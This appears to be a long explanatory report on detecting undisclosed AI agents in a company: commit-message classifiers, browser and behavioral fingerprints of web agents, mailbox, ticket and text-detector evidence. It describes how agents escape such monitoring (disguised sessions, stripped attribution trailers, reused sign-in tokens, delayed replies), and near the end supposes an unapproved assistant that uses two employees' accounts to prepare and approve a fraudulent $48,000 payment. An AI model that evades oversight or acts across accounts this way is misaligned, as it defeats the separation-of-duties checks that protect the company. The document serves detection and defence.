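A detector in use will have to classify commits from agents that weren't in its training data. Horikawa and colleagues simulated this by leaving out one agent at a time, along with every repository where it appeared. XGBoost scored 0.702 for Claude Code and 0.706 for Copilot. TF-IDF, the better detector in the main test, fell to 0.524 for Claude Code and 0.630 for Copilot, apparently because the vocabulary it had learned from other agents was little help in identifying a new one.

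The threshold carried over even less well. With the cutoff that worked best on the other four agents, XGBoost found 0.5% of Claude Code's commits, or about 700 of 141,034. Detectors scored 0.893 or higher on Cursor, Devin and Jules when each was left out of training, but the Devin test had only 75 agent commits. Those detectors had also trained on many long messages from Claude Code, which may have helped them recognize other agents that write long messages.

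AgenTag had a ROC AUC of 0.84 when distinguishing a new agent from four known agents. This result looks better, but the test didn't include people, so it doesn't measure whether the detector can tell an unseen agent from a person.

Performance also changed over time. The researchers trained XGBoost on commits from June 2025 and tested it on each later month without updating it. For Copilot, the model's ROC AUC fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August. The model's age alone can't explain the drop, because performance later recovered and detectors trained on newer data did worse in the same months. A more likely explanation is a change in how Copilot's work reached the repositories. The share of its messages with an "Initial plan" line fell from 26.3% in February to 8.8% in April and later recovered.

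For Claude Code, TF-IDF trained only on June 2025 data scored 0.631 on August 2026 data, while a version retrained on every month through July 2026 scored 0.801. For Copilot, more training data did not clearly improve XGBoost's score.

### Why the headline figures differ

| Question | Item classified | Agents' share of the test | Headline result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which of five agents wrote this? | Pull request | 100% | F1 of 97.2% |
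| Did an agent or a person write this? | Pull request | 50% | F1 of 0.89 |
| Did an agent or a person write this? | Commit | 5.9% | ROC AUC up to 0.859, precision up to 33.2% |

The first result is the highest partly because the classifier never had to consider that a person might be the author.

Pull requests also contain more evidence than commits. Each has a title, a description and often several commit messages, while a single commit may have only a ten-word message. Given only commit messages, AgenTag scored 0.77 on a balanced sample. Under similar conditions, the best detector that Horikawa and colleagues tried scored nearly the same, 0.78, on their balanced sample.

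Most of the remaining gap comes from how much of the test data agents wrote. If AgenTag made mistakes equally often on agents and people, and agents wrote 5.9% of pull requests, about a third of its flags would be correct, which is close to the best precision in the commit study.

Weighted F1 can hide poor detection of agent commits. On the full set of commits, TF-IDF had a weighted F1 of 0.919, but human commits carry 94% of the weight in that average, so a detector that never flagged anything would score about 0.91. For agent commits alone, TF-IDF's F1 was about 0.40.

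A detector's precision can also rise without the detector improving. An XGBoost model trained on data from June 2025, with its threshold fixed, rose from 2.8% to 32% precision for Claude Code over the following months. It ranked commits about as well as before, but Claude Code's share of the test commits had grown from 0.3% to 10.8%. The model missed more than 90% of Claude Code's commits in each of those months.

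### Errors in the labels

All these scores depend on knowing who wrote the test items, and the human labels are unreliable. Ghaleb searched the 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels as human and found explicit signs of an AI agent, such as links to agent sessions and trailers naming a tool, in 334 of them (5.0%). The true share of agent-assisted work is probably higher, because the search could detect only agent use that left such signs.

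AgenTag's scores support that suspicion. The detector had no access to the marks, yet they appeared in 39.1% of the "human" pull requests that it rated more than 90% likely to be an agent's. Ghaleb read the 40 with the highest scores. Fourteen disclosed AI use, and another 16 had the structured style typical of agents but no disclosure. Style alone can't show whether an agent wrote those 16, since a careful person may use the same structure.

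Some of a detector's apparent false alarms may therefore be correct. Horikawa and colleagues had removed commits with recognized marks from their human group, but unmarked agent commits could remain. If agents wrote 5% of the commits in that group, and TF-IDF flagged them at the same rate as the labeled agent commits, about 60% of its flags would be correct instead of 33%.

That is probably the optimistic case, because the agent commits in the test came from developers who had left the marks in place. Someone who turns off the trailer to hide an agent may also shorten its messages, and the detector would then catch fewer of them. Horikawa and colleagues say that the direction of the bias is unknown, and that finding commits whose marks they had removed differs from finding undisclosed agents.

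Some commits also combine human and agent work, so neither label fits. In October 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, submitted a set of kernel patches made with Claude Code. According to Slashdot, the agent wrote the code, tests and first documentation under his direction, and he ran the benchmarks himself.

### What a maintainer can do

Horikawa and colleagues recommend that maintainers who need to know which commits an agent wrote require contributors to disclose it. One way to enforce this is to have the automated checks on each proposed change look for a disclosure trailer in the commit message.

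An organization could require every commit message to include either `Assisted-by: LLM` or `Assisted-by: none`, and reject any commit with neither. If it required the line only when an agent had helped, a missing line could mean that the developer wrote the code, forgot the rule, or used a tool with the line turned off. Requiring a statement on every commit makes an honest developer much less likely to leave an agent unmarked by accident, though the check can't tell whether the statement is true. The organization should run the check again on the final commit after a squash, because merging can drop the line.

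A company can go further than an open-source project because it controls its developers' accounts and settings. Acme can give a coding agent its own account, so the author field names the agent even if someone edits the commit message. It can also stop its administrators from turning off Cursor's trailer. Agent vendors could store the attribution in signed commit metadata, as Horikawa and colleagues suggest, so it survives edits and squashing better than a line of text.

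Detection scores are still useful for deciding which unmarked commits to read first. Agents wrote 31.6% of the 1% of commits that XGBoost ranked highest, about five times their share of all commits. But that top 1% contained only 5.3% of the agents' commits, so it can't be used to estimate how much code agents write. A project could start by sorting commits by message length and size of change, since that simple baseline did about as well as XGBoost.

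When a commit ranks high, the maintainer can ask the contributor how they made it and review the code as usual. Rejecting it because of the score would be unfair to people who write detailed commit messages. The maintainer should also test the detector every month on newly marked commits from each agent, because a change in one vendor's template could make an old threshold useless.

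## Telling an agent's browser session from a person's

A repository receives only the finished commit, but a web application can also record how an entry was made, down to single key presses. Suppose Ana signs in to Acme's finance system, opens the form for new suppliers and lets an agent in her browser fill it in. The log shows only Ana's name, but the key presses and pointer movements the page received may be very different from those she would have produced.

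### What a web application can observe

When Ana's browser connects, the finance system receives her network address and an opening message that lists the encryption methods her browser supports. Each request has headers, short lines of text that name the browser and describe the request. Once the page loads, its JavaScript (code that runs inside the browser) can read the screen size, time zone, installed fonts and number of processor cores. A combination of such properties is called a browser fingerprint because it is often distinctive enough to identify a particular computer.

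The same code can record what happens on the page. Pressing a key produces one event and releasing it produces another. Moving the mouse produces a stream of events with the pointer's position, and scrolling, clicking and pasting produce events too. From these events, the application can work out how long each key stayed down, what path the pointer took and how long the gaps between events lasted, which together form a behavioral fingerprint. Agents often pause while the model chooses the next action.

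How much of this differs from Ana's usual session depends on where the agent runs.

| Evidence | Agent in a vendor's cloud | Agent in Ana's own browser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network address | A data center's or a rented home connection's | Ana's |
| Encryption methods offered | Sometimes unusual | Usually the same as Ana's |
| Screen, fonts and processor | The remote machine's | Ana's laptop's |
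| Typing, pointing and scrolling | The agent's | The agent's |
| Pauses | The agent's | The agent's |

### Why an ordinary browser gives little away

For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (early 2026), Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues sent six web agents and several older automation tools to websites they had built, and analyzed 1,383 visits. Agents running on the researchers' own computers used those computers' network addresses. One of them, Claude for Chrome, is an extension that lets Anthropic's model operate the user's browser. Its opening messages matched the same three patterns as those of a person using the same version of Chrome. ChatGPT Agent, which runs in the cloud, had a pattern that no other tool shared.

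Browser properties have a similar weakness. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found that three agents (OpenAI's Atlas, the open-source Browser Use, and Claude for Chrome) had identical browser fingerprints on the same Mac. For most agents that ran locally, the fingerprint changed only when the researchers changed the computer. An agent in Ana's browser would therefore probably have her laptop's fingerprint.

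Fayolle and colleagues distinguished all six of their agents from people by combining network data, headers and browser properties. The local agents ran on the same two computers the people used, so hardware differences didn't reveal them. But two computers are too few to estimate how often other people's browsers would look like an agent's. Some of the agents also launched a separate automated browser with its own settings, and modes meant to hide the automation often made it easier to detect. An extension in Ana's everyday browser probably leaves far fewer traces.

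### Seven agents and 56 students on the same site

Wang and colleagues built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, putting three cheap keyboards in a shopping cart, and posting a summary of a forum discussion. They ran seven agents 1,000 times each: the three mentioned above, ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's Comet, Manus and the open-source Skyvern. They also recruited 56 undergraduates, who did the tasks on their own computers and contributed 546 sessions. Every visitor received a separate copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew who had produced each session.

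They then trained XGBoost classifiers to choose among eight answers: a person or one of the seven agents.

| Information used | Number of features | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Browser properties | 418 | 0.82 |
| Behavior | 50 | 0.999 |
| Both | 468 | 1.000 |

When the classifier that used browser properties made mistakes, it mostly confused one agent with another. It easily distinguished people from agents because no student shared a fingerprint with an agent. Wang and colleagues caution that this was because the students used their own computers, and that agents and people may well share fingerprints in practice.

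The behavioral differences were large. The next table shows how each visitor entered text, with average times in milliseconds.

| Visitor | Way of entering text | Key held down | Gap between keys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | Key presses | 97 | 120 |
| Manus | Key presses | 53 | 1.4 |
| Skyvern | Key presses for the last 20 characters, the rest at once | 11 | 9.5 |
| Browser Use | Key presses | 10 | 5.3 |
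| Claude for Chrome | Whole field at once, or key presses if told to type | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| ChatGPT Agent | Paste with a keyboard shortcut | 67 | none |
| Atlas and Comet | Paste | none for the text | none |

The students also typed far less regularly. The time between their keystrokes had a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds, compared with less than 1 millisecond for every agent that typed. ChatGPT Agent made a mistake few Mac users would make, pasting with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

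When a student moved the mouse to a button, the page received a continuous stream of positions. The agents' pointers jumped straight to the target, with a single movement event just before the click. The agents also scrolled in jumps, though ChatGPT Agent scrolled farther and for longer on average than the students.

Some of these clues would be less useful at Acme. The classifier's most important feature was whether the visitor had pasted anything, and accounts clerks may paste invoice numbers from emails all day. The second most important feature, which described the curves in the pointer's path, is better evidence, but a clerk who moves through a form with the Tab key produces no pointer path.

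The near-perfect scores also depended on the tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained the behavioral classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, F1 fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flights. These scores count confusing one agent with another as an error, so the classifier may still have been better at the simpler job of telling agents from people. Adding browser properties raised F1 to between 0.93 and 0.97. But the agents used the same computers in training and testing, so the classifier could partly have been recognizing the computers, which wouldn't help it detect an agent on Ana's laptop.

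The behavioral classifier was also slow. It needed about three minutes of activity to reach its best score, and most of the agents had typically finished their task by then. Adding browser properties cut the time to about one minute.

### The comparison with Cloudflare

Wang and colleagues also tested the AI-blocking controls in the free plan from Cloudflare, a website security company. The controls blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed their tasks. The researchers' own classifier detected all seven. Manus was on Cloudflare's list of known bots, so Cloudflare probably relied on Manus identifying itself, which agents do only voluntarily.

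The comparison favors the researchers' classifier, which had trained on hundreds of sessions from each of these agents on the same site. The Cloudflare controls had no such training and are meant mainly to stop programs that collect web pages in bulk. Fayolle and colleagues found that another free Cloudflare feature, Bot Fight Mode, blocked only traffic from known data centers, so it wouldn't affect an agent on an employee's laptop. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) describes another Cloudflare system, Precursor, which analyzes interaction throughout a session. Wang and colleagues didn't test Precursor, so their result shows only that a website can't rely on Cloudflare's free controls to stop agents.

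### Does a detector need a separate class for agents?

Many bot detectors output one of two labels, human or bot. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) examined how such detectors classify an agent. They trained four models on 5,000 examples of people and bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a common tool for controlling a browser from a program.

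| Two-class model | Agents passed as human |
| --- | --- |
| MLP, a simple neural network | 39.1% |
| SAINT, a larger neural network for tabular data | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
| XGBoost | 0% |

The researchers then added a third class for agents. They trained three kinds of model ten times each, and F1 for agents was 1.000 in all 30 runs. Each run tested only about 154 agent sessions, so a perfect result is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 2.4%.

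The three-class detectors that Choudhary and colleagues tested probably improved on the two-class ones mostly because they had trained on about 700 agent sessions, while the two-class detectors had trained on none. The researchers argue instead that two-class detectors fail because they have no category for agents, but they acknowledge that a two-class model would also catch agents if its training data labeled them as bots. XGBoost caught every agent with only two classes and no agents in its training data, although the researchers consider this a coincidence of the features it used. A third class is still useful to a website that wants to admit agents and block other bots. Acme first needs to know whether Ana or a program filled in the form, and two classes are enough for that.

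### The signal comes from the automation software

Choudhary and colleagues expected agents to have a recognizable rhythm, pausing while the model decides and then acting in a burst, and designed four features to measure it. When they removed features from the detector one at a time, they could drop all four without missing an agent. The detector still caught every agent when only two features remained, the rate of pointer-movement events and the variation in how long the mouse button stayed down.

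Both features reflect how Playwright operates the mouse. A person produces many movement events on the way to a button and holds each click for a slightly different time. Playwright produces few movement events, and its clicks all last almost the same time. The detector therefore recognizes the software that carries out the model's choices and needs no information about the model's reasoning.

Fixed scripts can use the same software as agents. Suppose Acme's developers have a Playwright script that tests the supplier form every night, with no language model involved. It could easily behave like an agent and be misclassified, as the package downloads were by the simple rules on laptops. The three-class study couldn't test for this mistake because it simulated its bots by drawing each feature from a statistical distribution instead of recording real programs. The detector's perfect separation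 of agents from simulated bots is therefore no evidence that it can tell an agent from a real Playwright script.

Xu and Li used working bots, recording 720 visits by 12 people, six bot configurations and three agent configurations across three shopping tasks. They wanted to let websites admit agents while keeping simple scripts out. Four classifiers using 40 features averaged 95.8% accuracy on tasks that weren't in their training data, so agents and scripts evidently differed measurably on that site. But with only nine software configurations, the classifiers may have learned to recognize those particular programs.

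Choudhary and colleagues also expect their detector to miss agents that control the whole desktop, because it relies on automation software and these agents send their input through the operating system, as a physical mouse does. The detector may work on some browser extensions, since Wang and colleagues saw the same pointer jumps from Claude for Chrome.

### People solving CAPTCHAs and agents doing other work

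The people and the agents in the three-class study did different tasks. The human data came from a public collection of more than 14,000 sessions in which people solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. These people used only a mouse and didn't type, scroll or move between pages. The agents did ten other tasks, including filling in forms, logging in and reading Wikipedia. A model could therefore have scored well just by classifying every session that included typing as an agent's.

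Choudhary and colleagues checked for this by removing the features for typing, scrolling and pauses. F1 for agents was still 1.000 with the nine remaining measures of pointer movement, clicks and event timing. That rules out the most obvious shortcut, but the two groups still weren't comparable. Solving a CAPTCHA is mostly pointer work, so it probably produces more movement events per second than reading a bill does. The researchers also had to resample the human pointer tracks to 60 points a second and reconstruct the clicks, so differences in recording could have affected the two features the detector relied on most.

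FP-Agent is better evidence that pointer movement distinguishes agents from people, because its students and agents did the same tasks on the same site. The three-class study is useful for showing that a detector can ignore the pauses, but its perfect score isn't a reliable estimate of how well the method would work in an office.

Two of the study's six authors work at the company Kontext, and the other four are at the Technical University of Munich. The authors promise to release their code and data when the paper is published, which would let others check the result.

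The paper also reports no misses in 22,990 predictions, including predictions on agents that tried to look human. Those predictions came from running ten versions of each model on the same 2,299 sessions, and many of the undisguised sessions were also in the training data. But in a later study, *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026), a set of passive checks flagged none of the 12 sessions run by a deliberately disguised agent.

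### Identifying the product or the model

If Acme concludes that a program filled in the form, it may want to know which program. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which product was visiting a site. They built seven pages with small traps, such as a button that appears only when the pointer rests on a panel. Six agent systems visited the site 30 times each: AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Thirty people also took part, and three conventional web crawlers (programs that collect pages by following links) made 30 visits each.

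| Information used | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Timing of requests | 85.7% |
| Connection settings | 76.7% |
| Request headers | 82.0% |
| Behavior on the page | 100% |

The last row covers only agents and people, since the crawlers didn't run the code that records behavior.

The results for connection settings and headers need some caution because all 30 people used one researcher's laptop, a choice made to protect their privacy. The classifier recognized people from connection settings with an F1 of 0.97, but it could have learned to recognize the laptop. When the researchers removed the features most likely to identify a particular computer or network, the score fell to 0.84. The classifier also failed completely to identify Google's agent from its connection settings, which were almost the same as those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents.

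Timing is the easiest of these to collect, because an ordinary server log already contains it, but it was the worst at recognizing people, with an F1 of 0.54. Acme would probably have to add recording code to its pages to get good results.

The perfect score for behavior is partly due to the test site. Four of the six agents skipped the last task in all 30 of their runs, and the features included which pages each visitor had opened. A classifier could use that to narrow down which agent was visiting without using its typing or pointing.

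In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which language model an agent was using. They gave 14 models the same harness, the program that shows a model the page and carries out its choices. The models answered questions using Wikipedia and looked for products on Amazon, while code in the pages recorded their clicks, key presses, scrolling and page changes.

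The classifier's average F1 was between 73% and 79% on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing. The paper's headline figure of 96% is the score for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of tasks. The most informative features were the variation in the time between events, the average time between clicks and the delay before the first action. Pauses are more useful here than in the three-class study because every model used the same automation software, so the classifier couldn't tell the models apart by their software.

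These fingerprints transferred badly to new settings.

| Training and test data | Average F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Same tasks on the same site | 73–79% |
| Different tasks on the same site | 41–56% |
| A mixture of tasks on the same site | 71–81% |
| Different sites | 26–30% |
| Different harnesses, with six models | 10–21% |

Guessing among six models would score about 17%, so a classifier trained on one harness was practically useless on the other. Training on both harnesses brought the score back to 74–81%. The classifier also needed a fairly long session. Its average F1 was 27% after ten events and 72% after 100.

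The study included no people, because Lugoloobi and colleagues assume that the website's operator already knows the visitor is an agent. An investigator would therefore use their method second, after establishing that a session is an agent's. Acme could use it to check whether a suspicious session resembles one of its sanctioned agents. It would be less reliable at flagging a model that was absent from its training data. When the researchers left one model out of training, the ROC AUC for flagging it as unknown was above 0.60 in most cases, but it fell as low as 0.38 for Seed-2.0-Lite, which is worse than guessing. Lugoloobi and colleagues are more worried about operators of hostile websites, who could identify a visiting model and then choose an attack that works on it.

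### What carries over to a company's own applications

Acme has an advantage over a public website because it knows which computers its staff use. Browser properties can expose an agent running in a cloud browser, though not one running in Ana's own browser. In FP-Agent, for instance, Manus usually reported a Linux machine in the UTC time zone with no installed fonts. If all of Acme's laptops run Windows, a session like that under Ana's name is worth asking her about.

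An agent may also skip the page and use Ana's login session to send requests straight to the server, so the page's code has nothing to record. If the finance system saves a new supplier and the page's code recorded no key press, click or paste in the form beforehand, a program probably sent the request. Before concluding this, Acme should check that the recording code was working, because a browser extension could have blocked it.

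Pointer jumps and very regular typing are the best evidence of an agent working on the page in Ana's browser. The automation software produces these patterns, so they should carry over to a finance system better than clues that depend on a particular task. Acme would have to exclude its own test scripts and other approved automation, which is easier if those run under their own accounts.

The published error rates can't be applied directly to Acme's staff, because the people in these studies were undergraduates, CAPTCHA solvers and small groups of volunteers. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* measured a false positive rate of 2.58% for one set of checks, using human records from FP-Agent, but didn't test assistive tools such as screen readers. Suppose Acme's finance system has 1,000 sessions a day and undisclosed agents run 10 of them. With a 2.58% false positive rate, the checks would wrongly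 flag about 26 human sessions a day. Even if they also caught all 10 agent sessions, only 28% of the flags would be correct. Some people might be wrongly flagged every day because of how they work.

Sessions that Ana and an agent share are harder still to classify. Ana might sign in, read her messages for ten minutes, let the agent fill in one form and then carry on herself. In FP-Agent and the three-class study, each session came entirely from a person or entirely from an agent. A detector that averages over the whole session could miss the two minutes when the agent fills in the form. Acme should score each form separately, although a short form may provide too little behavior for a reliable answer.

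The best way to find out is to repeat FP-Agent's design inside the company. Acme could ask volunteers from the accounts department to enter suppliers in a test copy of the finance system, and have several agents do the same work on the same kind of laptop. Some sessions should switch between a person and an agent partway through, and Acme should also include the nightly test script. To get a realistic score, Acme should test the detector on volunteers, forms and agents that weren't in its training data. The recordings would contain the volunteers' keystroke timings, which are personal data, so Acme should collect only what the test needs. It would have to repeat the test when the form changes or an agent gets a major update.

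## Checking email, ticketing and finance systems

Acme can record key presses only on pages where it can add its own code. It can't add code to a mail service that Microsoft or Google runs, so it relies on the service's records and the messages themselves. Suppose Ana's account emails a supplier to promise payment by Friday, and Ana doesn't remember writing it. An administrator can first check which programs have access to her mailbox, then how and when the message was sent, and finally its wording.

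### Applications with access to the mailbox

When Ana connects an app to her Microsoft mailbox, Entra creates an entry for the app and records her consent. Petri recommends reviewing these consent records for past misuse. To trace the unexplained email, the administrator would look for an app with permission to send mail as Ana.

By default, Microsoft stops users from granting most permissions that let an app change data. An app that can send mail therefore probably has an administrator's approval or an old consent from Ana. Petri considers `offline_access` the most dangerous permission that staff can still grant without an administrator. It gives the app a refresh token, which the app can exchange for new access tokens while Ana is away. Acme can stop staff from granting this permission to new apps by requiring an administrator to approve each one.

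Many connected apps aren't agents. A sales database or a meeting scheduler may need the same permissions. Some agents also never appear on the list, because they sign in through one of Microsoft's own applications and so create no consent record. Petri describes three ways this can happen:

- Ana gives the agent her username and password. Multifactor authentication, which demands a second proof of identity, blocks this older kind of sign-in.
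- The agent shows Ana a short code, which she enters on Microsoft's sign-in page. An administrator can block these codes.
- The agent reuses a token that Microsoft issued to one of a family of its applications, because the rest of the family accepts it too. Microsoft offers no setting to turn this off, so Acme can only revoke tokens when it suspects misuse.

Entra then records a normal sign-in by Ana. An empty list of connected apps is therefore weak evidence that no agent has access.

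### How and when the message left

Mail logs may show whether a message went through a programming interface (API) or a mail client such as Outlook. If Ana always uses Outlook and an email from her account went through an API, some other program was involved. It could be an agent, Acme's invoicing software, or a mail app on Ana's phone that connects through the same API. The administrator can narrow down the possibilities by matching the program's identifier in the log to the list of connected apps. An agent that clicks "Send" in Ana's Outlook window leaves the same client record as Ana would.

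Reply times can point to an undisclosed agent when they are unusual for a person. An employee probably didn't type a detailed 200-word answer that was sent 20 seconds after the question arrived, or a run of replies sent at 3 a.m. during her vacation. But she may have pasted a standard answer, scheduled a message the day before or given a human assistant access to her mailbox. Ordinary reply times are weak evidence that no agent is involved, since anyone can set an agent to wait ten minutes before replying and stop at five o'clock.

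Acme should compare Ana's replies with her own earlier ones, because some people answer email all night. It can also run the timing rule on mail from before its staff had agents, where every message the rule flags is a false alarm.

### AI-text detectors on short messages

A text detector is tempting to use because it needs only the message. Many detectors measure how predictable the words are to a language model, since models tend to choose likely words. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) tested three detectors of this kind on passages of 10 to 200 tokens. A token is a word or part of one, and 200 tokens is roughly 150 English words. The human passages came from Wikipedia, news stories and Amazon reviews, and two small open models wrote the AI passages.

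The researchers set a separate threshold for each passage length, so that each detector would flag about 5% of human-written passages. The table shows recall for two of the detectors. Log-likelihood measures how predictable the tokens are on average, and Binoculars compares the predictions of two related models. The last column shows Binoculars' false positive rate when the researchers instead set one threshold on 200-token passages and used it at every length.

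| Tokens | Log-likelihood recall | Binoculars recall | Binoculars false positives, single threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.7% | 10.5% | 29.4% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 59.1% | 6.8% |

Suppose Acme checks 1,000 messages of 50 tokens each, and AI wrote 50 of them. With the right threshold for that length, Binoculars would flag about 11 of the AI messages and 48 of the human ones, so fewer than one in five flags would be correct.

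The single threshold fails because a short passage gives the detector fewer tokens to average, so scores for human writing spread out and more of them cross the line. If the average human score stays the same at every length, a threshold with false positive rate α at length n₀ has this rate at length n:

α(n) = 1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the point that leaves a share α above it (1.645 for 5%). For a threshold set at 200 tokens and a message of 50, the square root is 0.5 and the predicted false-positive rate is about 21%. The measured rate was 16.7%. With log-likelihood, the false-positive rate fell on short passages because the average score for human text dropped sharply. At ten tokens, the long-text threshold flagged only 1% of human passages, but it also missed more of the AI text.

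Janga and Zhan propose that a detector give no verdict at text lengths where its recall is too low. Only Binoculars at 200 tokens met a 50% recall requirement, and nothing met an 80% requirement. They estimate that log-likelihood would need about 1,100 tokens to reach 80%. Different kinds of writing also need different thresholds. At 50 tokens, the same log-likelihood threshold flagged 13.2% of human-written Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of human-written news passages.

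A detector trained on examples can do much better. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of Kazakh text, a trained classifier flagged 26.9% of 50-word human texts as AI at its default threshold. With a threshold chosen for that length, it flagged 1.5% of them and caught 79.4% of the AI excerpts. But this kind of detector can miss many texts from models unlike those in its training data. With length-specific thresholds, one version caught 98.7% of texts from models similar to those it was trained on, but only 45.9% and 61.3% of texts from two models built for Kazakh.

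Other evaluations found that detectors work less well on short texts. In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025), every detector performed worse as the researchers cut student essays from about 300 words to 50. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that human texts wrongly flagged as AI were most often 34 words long, about the length of many work emails.

An agent that answers email can also draw on earlier messages in the thread. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) found that social media messages were harder to detect when the model had seen the conversation, and that larger models were generally harder to detect. The models in Janga and Zhan's test were small and had no email thread to imitate, so their recall figures may be too high for a current agent. But the social media study didn't test workplace email, so Acme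 would need to measure error rates on its own messages.

### Whether people recognize agents in live chat

Ana's colleagues know how she writes and can ask questions in a chat. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice an AI agent when they haven't been warned about it. They put 786 people into three-member text chats to work on a shared task. Some teammates were undisclosed agents, and afterward each participant judged whether each teammate was a person or an AI.

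Participants labeled 31.7% of the agents and 27.6% of the people as AI, which was no better than chance. Those who knew more about AI weren't reliably better. A classifier trained on features of the dialogue could tell agents from people, with a ROC AUC of 0.983. In groups with two people and one agent, it picked out the agent 95.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The agents used fewer function words (such as "the" and "of"), a wider vocabulary and a more positive tone than the people did.

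Participants tended to suspect teammates who replied quickly. But reply speed didn't reliably separate agents from people in the mixed groups, and the classifier did equally well without it. An office that treats a fast chat reply as a sign of AI will probably wrongly accuse employees who type fast.

The classifier had a large advantage because it was trained on agents from the same researchers as the ones it had to detect. It could also use a whole group conversation, which averaged about 35 messages, whereas a single email provides much less evidence. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) points out that most detection research deals with single texts rather than dialogue, so there is less evidence on how well such classifiers work on new agents.

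People are better at spotting agents when they know one may be present. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports a group-chat test in which people and AI systems tried to identify one another. People were right 72.1% of the time and AI judges 46.9%. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), middle school students played a game against agents that imitated them. The students voted correctly 79.3% of the time on the first day and 86.7% on the second, although the agents had more personal information by then.

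Those scores probably overstate how well people can detect AI agents. With three students and three agents, a student who voted at random for another player would be right 60% of the time in the first round. Each student could also easily spot the agent that claimed to be them. The agents used GPT-4o mini, an old, small model.

The students' methods may be more useful to Acme than their scores. The students moved from judging the wording to asking about things the agent couldn't know, such as the color of the wall. Ben can do the same if he doubts a chat message from Ana, but an agent with access to her mailbox can look up anything she has put in writing. He should ask about something they only discussed aloud, or call her. Knowing her style isn't enough. In an earlier experiment cited by Schumacher and colleagues, close friends and relatives failed to identify an AI imitation 44% of the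 time.

### AI drafts and agent messages

Even a perfect text detector wouldn't settle who sent the email to the supplier.

| | Ana sends it | An agent sends it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana wrote the text | She types an email | The agent sends a template she wrote |
| AI wrote the text | She asks a chatbot for a draft, reads it and sends it | The agent writes an answer and sends it |

A text detector can at best tell whether a person or an AI wrote an email (the table's rows), but the investigation is about who sent it (the columns). If Ana read a chatbot's draft and sent it, she decided to promise payment by Friday, but if an agent sent it, she may not know about the promise. A detector would treat both emails the same way, and it would classify the template in the top right cell as human-written.

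The connected apps, the sending program and the timing are better evidence of who sent an email than its text. Some emails involve both an agent and a person, as when an agent prepares a message and an employee clicks "Approve". A log of that click shows that the employee's account approved the message, but the employee may have clicked without reading it. The administrator should ask what the employee remembers before drawing a conclusion from the text.

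### What a ticket history reveals

Ticketing systems usually keep a history of each ticket. Ticket 310 asks Ben whether the goods on bill 1042 arrived. Suppose the supplier adds a four-page delivery note at 11:20:00, and the history then shows these updates under Ben's name:

| Time | Source | Update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11:20:06 | API | Adds a comment: "Two of the five boxes are missing" |
| 11:20:08 | API | Changes the status to "Waiting for supplier" |
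| 11:20:15 | API | Asks the supplier for proof of delivery |

The source shows that a program made the updates, and six seconds is too short for Ben to have read four pages. Neither fact distinguishes an agent from ordinary automation. Many companies have rules that change a ticket's status when a supplier replies, and a rule may run under the account of the employee who created it. A macro, which applies several saved changes with one click, also produces a burst of updates, even when Ben starts it himself.

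Acme can learn more from the sequence of steps, but only by comparing many tickets. A simple rule takes the same steps every time it is triggered. If Ben's account closes the ticket when the note is complete, requests proof when boxes are missing and searches the mailbox when the note is unreadable, something is choosing steps based on what the note means. Trying another method after an error is a further clue.

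A fixed workflow that uses a language model only to classify notes can look much like an AI agent, so an administrator would have to read the workflow's definition to tell them apart. It makes sense to list all rules and integrations first, exclude their updates from the search, and give each its own account.

Acme can estimate the error rate using old tickets for which it knows whether staff, fixed rules or sanctioned agents handled each one. Someone who hasn't seen those labels should try to work out who or what handled each ticket from its source, timing and sequence. Without such a test, a suspicious history is only a reason to ask Ben how he handles tickets.

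### When one agent prepares and approves a payment

Finance systems often require two people to make a payment, a control known as separation of duties. At Acme, Ana prepares payments and her colleague Dana approves them, so a fraudster who deceives Ana still needs Dana's approval.

Now suppose Ana and Dana both connect the same unapproved assistant to their accounts. A fraudster, posing as a supplier, emails new bank details with a bill for $48,000. The assistant treats the email as genuine and uses Ana's account to change the supplier's bank details and prepare the payment. It then uses Dana's account to compare the payment with the details it has just entered, and approves it because they match.

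The ledger shows two people, as the rule requires. The other records show one program:

| Record | Preparation | Approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name in the ledger | Ana | Dana |
| Time | 10:02:11 | 10:02:19 |
| Program identifier | assistant-77 | assistant-77 |
| Network address | A cloud provider's | The same address |
| Bill opened before the action | Yes | No |

Acme can search for this pattern in several ways:

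1. Compare the program, device, session and key fingerprint behind each preparation with those behind its approval. A shared network address alone means little, because everyone in the office may have the same one.
2. Look for any connected app that has permissions from both a preparer and an approver.
3. Measure how long approvals take. If Dana's account approves nearly every payment within ten seconds and never opens a bill, she probably isn't reviewing them. She may still be clicking "Approve" herself, so this exposes a missing check but doesn't prove that an agent acted.
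4. Look for approvals while Dana was on leave or in a meeting.
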